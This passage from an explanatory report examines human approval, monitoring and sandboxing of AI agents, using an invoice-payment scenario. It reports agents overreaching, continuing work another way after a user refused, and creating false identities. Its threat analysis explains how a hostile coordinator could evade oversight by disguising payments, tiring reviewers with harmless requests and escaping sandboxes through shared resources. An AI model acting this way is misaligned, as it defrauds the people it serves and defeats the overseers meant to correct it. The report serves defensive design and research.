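| The whole plan | One request before the mailbox search: find the invoices, match them to purchase orders, pay the matches and report | The payees, amounts and accounts, which nobody has looked up yet |
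| Each action | 24 requests: one mailbox search, twelve lookups and eleven payments | How the actions fit together, such as two payments for the same invoice |
| Irreversible actions only | Eleven payments, each with a payee, an amount and an account | An earlier, reversible step that makes a payment look right, such as adding a thief's account to the supplier register |
| Changes to the plan | Usually nothing, or perhaps a request to search again under a supplier's old name | A false payment that fits the original plan, or a change that it doesn't declare |

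The coordinator can hide much more from the manager if it also writes the approval requests. For example, it could describe a thief's account as the paper supplier's new one. Ordinary software should therefore build each request from the actual order and the company's records. It should also let the executor carry out only what the manager saw, as Jing's single-use approvals do. The same software can compare every action with the approved plan to catch changes the coordinator didn't declare. The designers, not the coordinator, should decide which actions count as irreversible.

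In the invoice run, the most useful time to ask the manager is after the lookups and before the first payment, when she can compare all the payees, amounts and accounts in one list. She may also remember that the paper arrived damaged, which is information the policy gate doesn't have.

### How often people refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, eleven served the tasks the person had set and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

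- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automatic screening.** A language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It passed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **The participant's own policy.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. An "ask" rule brought each such action back to the participant for a decision.

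The table gives the share of overreaching requests that people approved when the assistant asked.

| Overreaching action | Approval of each action | Automatic screening | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
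| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

These rates cover different groups of people, so they don't show that writing a policy made people more willing to approve. In the first two arrangements, every participant decided on all seven actions. In the third, participants saw an action only if their own rule for it was "ask". Ten of the 35 people with a policy chose "never" for private information, so the software blocked those requests and the 73.9% excludes those ten people. Two others chose "allow". Counting all 35, the assistant read the messages in 19 cases, or 54%.

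A fairer comparison counts every overreaching action, whether a person or a rule decided it. By that measure, 60% went through under people's own policies, compared with 40% under approval of each action and 46% under automatic screening. Yan preregistered this as the main comparison, committing to the measure before collecting the data. After statistical adjustment, policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had also predicted that policies would save time and better match people's earlier preferences, but the data supported neither.

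More than half of the people in the policy group were recruited later, in a round that assigned everyone to that group. Without them, the gap between the policy group and the group that approved each action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. But the two arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

The policies were weak largely because they decided so little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Every request for private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate request, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for it. The 35 felt about as much in control as the other participants did, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor measure of an approval system.

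The 40% figure probably overstates how often people miss something harmful. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, and some people may have been happy for the assistant to call the airport. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

### Approving without reading

Outside experiments, some users stop reading approval requests or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused their file access or could be made to do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode", and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script may show only the script's name,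 so approving it permits whatever instructions the script contains. The equivalent in the invoice run would be a request to send the bank a file called "October payments" without listing the payments.

The counts don't show how often review fails, because people tend to report damage and not the occasions when a reviewer prevented it. Zhong and colleagues also found that review contributed to fewer reports than the other two sources of trouble they identified, the model (168 reports) and the software around it (218).

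They propose replacing most advance approvals with one review of the results. Their file system, YoloFS, lets an agent work but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed instead of the commands that changed them. The user must still approve reads of sensitive files in advance, since nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents detected and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so a user could still reject them but would first have to notice the problem. The payments executor could work similarly, preparing transfers as drafts for the manager to release together.

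Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners handle approval requests. They interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default, with some people choosing more than one answer. A third (33.6%) reported becoming less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual behaviour may be worse.

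But 76.6% of respondents reported checking more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This supports asking people to approve mainly consequential actions. It also suggests that a hostile coordinator could avoid scrutiny by making a harmful request look like the routine ones before it.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests to its users. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. A coordinator that learned to stop asking the manager about requests she usually approves could end up relying on approvals she gave without really deciding.

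Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then sent no more requests but continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusal. If the manager refuses a payment, the software should block every way of paying that invoice, not just the rejected order, until she changes her mind.

### When more requests catch fewer problems

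Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, and a tired reviewer approves more bad actions. Beyond a certain point, the system loses more through fatigue than it gains by showing the reviewer additional actions. Turan models this with a formula for the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action:

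r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

- ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled.
- C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring.
- r(ℓ) is the chance of catching a dangerous action at that point. It never falls below 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 90% at the 30th, half at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward.

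Suppose a company's assistants propose 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A policy gate ranks the actions by risk and sends the riskiest to one manager, who can review 25 a day. The numbers of dangerous actions below are illustrative, and the dangerous actions are assumed to arrive at regular intervals.

| Actions the manager reviews | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones she never sees | Dangerous ones she is expected to miss | Total that go through |
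|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the middle row, every fifth request is dangerous. The manager catches the first five dangerous requests, then has a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of catching the other three, so she misses 0.6 on average. Two more dangerous actions never reach her. If she reviewed all 100 actions, she would see those two, but she would be too tired to catch many of the later dangerous ones.

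Asking less often helps only if the gate selects the actions that most need review. If it picked 40 actions at random, only about four would be dangerous. The other six dangerous actions would go through unseen and the manager would miss another 0.4 on average, for a total of 6.4, which is worse than reviewing everything.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones.

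This evidence comes from modelling, not a trial with people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the result follows largely from that assumption. The three "reviewers" who rated the actions' risk were language models playing different roles, and they agreed only moderately. Yan's experiment doesn't show a fatigue effect either, since people who saw ten requests approved slightly more overreach than people who saw 18. But 18 requests in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

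Fatigue matters more if the coordinator is hostile, because it can choose how many requests to make and when to make the harmful one. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the gate sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, and never when it sent 26%. With about 100 harmless actions, the attack began to succeed even at the 26% setting. A daily limit on requests, with the rest waiting until the next day, would make it harder for a hostile coordinator to tire the manager. The coordinator could still use up the limit to delay legitimate payments.

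### Showing what the steps add up to

A request can look harmless when the damage depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in that request reveals the problem, because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

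They designed an approval display that connects such a request to its history:

1. Software outside the agent records each tool call and its effects. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.
2. The software gives each new file the history of every input, much as CaMeL's labels do for values.
3. Before a consequential action, the software works out what the action and its history would achieve together. It compares this with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Unknown means that the record is incomplete.
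4. The reviewer sees the original restriction, the exact action and one sentence about the combined effect. In the example, the sentence explains that the report contains material from the individual rows and would go to the auditor. Links lead to the supporting records, and the reviewer decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, assigning 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

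| Display | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Restriction, linked history and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

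Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays contained the same facts, so comparing them is the best test of the new arrangement. After adjustment, the new arrangement cut approval of bad requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

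The analysis was not preregistered. The volunteers also knew the task was to judge requests, and they saw far more bad ones than an office manager would. Someone who sees one false payment a year may be much less alert.

In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues had the software block actions on its own, refusing both violations and unknown cases. With one small language model as the agent, attacked runs that caused a forbidden effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. These results come from a different set of cases, so they can't show whether software does better than people. They support having software refuse clear violations, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing.

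In the invoice run, this kind of display could expose a payment to an account that the coordinator had just added to the supplier register. An ordinary request would show a registered supplier and a registered account. This display would add that the account entered the register ten minutes earlier and came from an email. A hostile coordinator couldn't omit this unless it could alter the recording software. But Hossain and colleagues tested only agents that hostile text had hijacked, and they gave the volunteers correct statements, so whether people would notice a wrong or incomplete statement remains untested.

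### Approving plans and changes to them

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of 24, but there is little evidence on how well people judge plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on a plan this way is safe only if other software prevents the agent from departing from it. Salerno and colleagues cite another study, in which 48 participants preferred checking intermediate steps to a single check at the end, but this preference doesn't show how many harmful steps they caught.

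None of these studies measured whether people notice a harmful step in a plan, or a harmful change to one. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers a set of plans, some with a harmful step, and counting how many of the harmful plans they reject. They could also show one group only the change to a plan and another group the whole revised plan. The first group would have less to read but might miss how the change interacts with the rest. Drexler's proposal that people choose among rival plans would give reviewers something to compare, but it needs the same kind of test.

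Even a perfect reviewer can't judge payees and amounts that the plan doesn't specify, so the manager has to check the payment list later or rely on the gate's rules.

### Can people oversee agents at all?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents leave people unable to oversee them. A user has to do their own work while judging the agent's, and the agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Those who leave the work to an agent lose practice at it, so they are least prepared for the rare, serious failures when their judgment matters most. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

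They add that poor review could make future agents worse. If developers train agents using approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to accept. The agents could then learn to write requests that discourage scrutiny, without anyone intending it.

The opposing view is that approval can work if it is selective and informative. Turan's model supports making it selective, if the gate ranks risks well, and the drop from 55% to 24% in Hossain and colleagues' test supports making it informative. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend reviewing related actions in batches and requiring explicit checks before consequential ones. But they think better displays aren't enough and that employers also have to give reviewers time, breaks and regular practice, and stop rewarding them for speed.

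The disagreement is over whether improvements seen in a short test would last for months when bad requests are rare. The experiments can't settle this because bad requests were common in them. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were overreach, and in Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were bad. The evidence that people's skill would decline is also incomplete. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from earlier kinds of automation, other uses of AI such as essay writing, and people's accounts of their own experience. It makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't show how quickly people get worse at deciding whether to approve an agent's actions.

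A company can measure this among its own staff by planting known errors, one of the checks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It could occasionally add a false invoice to the manager's list, with the bank transfer disabled, and record whether she refuses it. If she repeatedly approved false invoices, that would show that her approval no longer offers much protection. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff.

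They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. The manager could write down which suppliers she expects to pay, and roughly how much, before she opens the coordinator's list. This would take a few minutes a month, and she could then compare the list with notes that a hostile coordinator had no part in writing.

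## How well has isolation held in tests and in use?

Isolation has a good record in ordinary software, but its record in AI agent systems is shorter and more mixed, partly because components that looked separate still shared folders, networks or services. Comparisons of system layouts have found none that is always safest, though agents resist false information better when they can check it against a second source. No test has measured how well isolation contains a capable coordinator that works against its designers for months.

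### Five flaws in OpenSSH

After splitting OpenSSH into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child, Provos and colleagues examined five security flaws in the program and its libraries. Each could have given an attacker full control of the machine. Three worked before login, and the split would have confined the attacker to a child process with almost no permissions. The other two needed a valid login, and the split would have left the attacker with only the permissions a logged-in user already had.

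Some of these flaws were unknown when Provos and colleagues built the split, which makes them better evidence because nobody could have designed around them. One was in a compression library written by other developers, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. Still, five flaws are a small sample, and the designers were evaluating their own work.

They also acknowledged that a captured child process could still use up the machine's processing time and contact other computers on the local network that trust the machine's address. The split restricted what the child could request from the monitor, but not its network access.

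### 115 critical flaws in Linux

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) studied a much larger set of flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, and a serious flaw in any line can expose everything. A microkernel keeps only a few thousand lines in the core and runs the rest, such as file storage and networking, as separate programs with limited permissions.

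Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 critical Linux flaws on record in late 2017. For each, they asked what the same flaw would do to a security-critical application on a microkernel system with all of Linux's functions. The application needed the network, the disk and the screen. Two of the researchers classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They assumed the worst case, so if a flaw might let an attacker run any code in the affected part, they counted it as doing so. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

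| Effect on the application in the split system | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, if a mathematical proof shows that the core is correct | 12 | 11% |
| One service stops working | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as before | 5 | 4% |

By this count, 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, with a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. But in the 43 cases in the fourth row, the attacker could no longer take over the whole machine but could still steal or alter something, which matters to anyone mainly concerned about data.

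Biggs and colleagues studied a hypothetical operating system and assumed an application written to trust each service as little as possible. Their model was seL4, a microkernel that has a proof of correctness and that Heiser also helped develop. Heiser concedes in a later article, *seL4* (2026), that small kernels reduce the openings for attack without removing them, and that several commercial microkernel systems have had critical flaws.

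One of the five flaws the split wouldn't have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed an internal data connection that also reached the phone's start-up software. An attacker who took control of the driver could therefore change what ran before the kernel started, which even a perfect kernel couldn't prevent.

### From software bugs to models that search

Both studies assume that the attacker already controls one part completely. That is also the right assumption for a hostile coordinator, so the reasoning about containment applies to agent systems too.

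The percentages describe flaws in code that developers had written before any split into isolated parts, and they consider each flaw alone. They don't account for a model trying to escape, which could look for faults in the new boundary or combine several small ones. Lefeuvre and colleagues found hundreds of such boundary faults in conventional programs. Human attackers also search for and combine faults, but an agent can keep trying with little effort and starts inside the system.

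A coordinator also needs more authority than most isolated software. A system can block a touchscreen driver from reading the company's files, but it has to let the coordinator in the invoice run order payments.

### Star, chain and mesh

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested whether the layout of a group of agents affects how often it carries out a harmful request from its user. In the star layout, a coordinator directed four specialists. In the chain, four specialists worked in a fixed order, and in the mesh, four could pass work to one another freely. Each specialist had only some of the tools. In the browser tasks, for example, one could open pages and another could fill in forms.

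The table gives results for the older GPT-4o. The first number is the share of harmful tasks the system completed, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks it completed.

| Layout | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 10.0% / 92.9% | 9.4% / 58.0% | 4.5% / 2.0% |
| Star | 31.0% / 97.6% | 17.5% / 48.0% | 9.1% / 0.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% / 95.2% | 42.5% / 56.0% | 15.9% / 0.0% |
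| Mesh | 7.0% / 81.0% | 20.6% / 54.0% | 13.6% / 0.0% |

The star did the most harm in the browser tasks but the least of the three group layouts in the other two settings. The desktop results are weak evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks, and the star and chain differed on just three. The ordinary desktop tasks were also too hard for GPT-4o in every layout.

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how much of the task each agent can see. A specialist in the star receives a single step, such as clicking a button, and can't tell what the step is for. In the mesh, each agent sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the coding chain, the work passes from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request may reach the later agents looking like a normal specification.

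Applying least privilege by dividing tools among executors makes harmful orders harder to recognise. In the browser tasks, a coordinator completed 5% of the harmful tasks with one executor that held all the tools, and 38% when the tools were split between two specialists. Limited tools still restrict the damage a compromised executor can do, but designers shouldn't count on executors to refuse harmful orders.

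The study didn't include a hostile coordinator. The closest evidence comes from harmful tasks that a sound coordinator failed to refuse and handed out as work. In the star, the system later refused 2 of 55 such tasks in the browser, 51 of 119 in coding and 9 of 16 on the desktop. A hostile coordinator could probably get fewer refusals, since it could word each order to avoid suspicion.

Layout mattered much less with a newer model, GPT-5.4, which completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and about 1% of harmful coding tasks in any of these layouts. On harmful desktop tasks, it completed 6.8% in the star and the mesh, and 11.4% in the chain and as a single agent. These results contradict Hagag and colleagues' statement that it never exceeds 3% in any layout. The star completed only 22% of the ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 42% for the single agent. None of these systems had a policy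 gate or a monitor, which might have changed the ranking.

### Why a second source can beat a central check

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of layouts, in which the user was honest but one channel between agents carried false information. The test used a customer service team of five agents: one dealt with the customer, one read the database, one had the company's policy, one handled transactions and one supervised. Each had access only to the information its role required. The team had to approve or deny requests such as refunds and warranty repairs.

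Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time, replacing its messages with relevant but false ones. They measured the attack success rate, the share of previously correct decisions that became wrong. Averaged over tasks and models, the rate ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a mesh. In a separate task, where identical agents debated mathematics and common-sense questions, the rate reached only about 7%.

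Li and colleagues attribute the gap to which agents have the facts. In customer service, a false message about a purchase date can mislead the supervisor because the supervisor has no copy of the record. In the debate, every agent has the question and can work out the answer itself.

A central checker has the same weakness if all its information comes through one channel. It can notice when a message contradicts itself, but not when a plausible message is false. In the invoice run, a supervisor that reads only the mail reader's report can't catch a thief's account number, however capable its model, but a simple check against the supplier register can. A second, independent source can therefore help more than a stronger checker.

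The mesh's advantage is smaller than the figures suggest, because a mesh has more channels to attack. Five agents have four one-way channels in a chain and 20 in a mesh. Suppose each channel has the same small chance, p, of carrying false information. The expected number of successful attacks is then about 4 × 0.35 × p = 1.4p in the chain and 20 × 0.10 × p = 2.0p in the mesh. The mesh is therefore safer if an attacker gets one channel, but not if each channel adds its own risk. A hostile agent in a mesh could also corrupt all four of its outgoing channels at once.

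Designers can get much of the benefit without a mesh by adding a second source only where it matters most. In customer service, 20% of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Li and colleagues' method ranks channels by predicted risk, using the layout and trial runs without attacks. A detector monitoring the top fifth of the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% when the channels were chosen at random. False alarms reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary tasks.

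In both studies, chains did worse than meshes, at least with GPT-4o and in customer service. But the order reversed with Llama 70B, an older model from Meta. Hagag and colleagues found that the mesh completed 36% of harmful browser tasks and the chain 26%.

### Separate components with shared resources

Attackers can use any channel that exists, including those that layout diagrams omit because the designers did not intend them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source agent systems that test other computers for security weaknesses. In these systems, a coordinating program runs the model and usually holds the passwords and keys. It sends commands to an executor, which in most of the systems runs inside a sandbox.

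Pasquini and colleagues assumed that an attacker owned the computer under test and had tricked the model into running hostile code in the executor. They then tried to get from the executor to the operator's computer, and succeeded to some degree with 10 of the 12 systems. Those 10 were the three systems without a sandbox and seven of the nine with one.

The failures had two main causes. Some executors could reach the coordinating program through a shared folder or network, and others had more permissions than their work required. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that separating the coordinating program from the executor is essential, but that designers must also justify and restrict every channel between them. They think two channels are enough for such systems, one for commands and their results and one for finished files. The executor should hold no secrets, and limits on its network traffic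 should be enforced where neither it nor the model can change them.

This research concerns an attack that spreads from a compromised executor to the coordinating program. The proposed design still trusts that program with the keys, but it doesn't trust the model. Pasquini and colleagues recommend running as few of the model's tools as possible in the coordinating program's environment.

Developers of the most capable models have had similar failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Before the breach, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate communicated through a shared service, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026).

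These failures confirm that every shared resource is part of the interface. A coordinator with four executors has eight one-way channels, but if all five components can read and write the same folder, the group has 20, as many as a mesh. It still lacks the mesh's main benefit, because no sound agent uses the extra channels to check anything.

In the invoice run, restricting the mail reader's reports to a fixed list achieves little if the mail reader can also leave a text file where the coordinator will read it. The same applies to a shared log, a notes field in the supplier register or a server that several components download software from. For each shared resource, designers need to list which components can write to it and which can read it, then remove any access the work doesn't require.

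### Is sandboxing enough?

Security specialists disagree about what such failures mean. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

One view is that the sandboxes were badly built. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have greatly changed the Hugging Face incident. The piece describes a scale for comparing sandboxes, with limits that a program can ignore at the bottom and, near the top, limits that the operating system enforces and nobody can lift once set. Coder has a commercial interest in this argument, but other evidence supports it. Green writes that an OpenAI team saw a warning sign in late May and didn't act until July. Most of the faults that Pasquini and colleagues found were also avoidable.

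Much stronger isolation is available too. Assuming an optimistic rate of one bug per 2,000 lines, Biggs and colleagues estimate that the Linux kernel has about 13,000 bugs. At that rate, the 9,000-line seL4 microkernel would have four or five before any proof of correctness. A strong sandbox also works without anyone knowing the model's goals.

A sandboxed agent can still do harm with the access its work requires. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes one standard setting that lets its coding agent change files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but blocks network access. OpenAI says this prevents a large class of bad behaviour. But the agent could still alter a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Tighter limits would disrupt ordinary work, so OpenAI also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intends.

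People outside the sandbox are another weak point, because a sandbox can't control how they respond once an agent can message them. The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute created false online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies.

The two sides are compatible. Better sandboxes would probably have prevented many of these failures, and a policy gate is useless if the coordinator can bypass it. But a coordinator's orders have to take effect outside its sandbox for it to do work such as paying an invoice, so a sandbox is necessary but can't be sufficient. If the coordinator is hostile, training can't provide the remaining protection, because it has already failed. That protection has to come from rules on the coordinator's orders and from people's decisions.

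### What the tests leave out

Tests of individual designs, such as CaMeL, Jing's separation of duties and Airlock, mostly used short runs and attacks the researchers prepared. The layout studies also used single tasks. None of these tests or studies shows what a capable coordinator could do if it worked against its designers for months.

Besides tiring the manager or behaving well until she trusted it, such a coordinator could learn which requests the gate refuses and leave information for its later sessions in files it is allowed to keep. The company would also be changing the system in the meantime, and each new tool or exception to a rule might give the coordinator another way around the restrictions.

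A short test can also miss a weakness that matters over a longer period. Suppose each attempt to get past a boundary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A test of 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing no successes. Over 1,000 attempts, or about six a day for six months, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the odds never change. A misbehaving coordinator would be more likely to succeed if it learned from its failures, and less likely if the system stopped it after a refused request, as OpenSSH's monitor does. But gates also refuse some requests from coordinators that are working properly, so a company that stopped its coordinator after every refusal would get little work done. It might be more practical to have a person investigate once refusals exceed a set number.

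Researchers could test isolation in a simulated company. They could instruct a strong model to steal money while doing its normal work, and let it run for months while staff maintain the system as usual. They should report how much it stole and how long it took anyone to notice.
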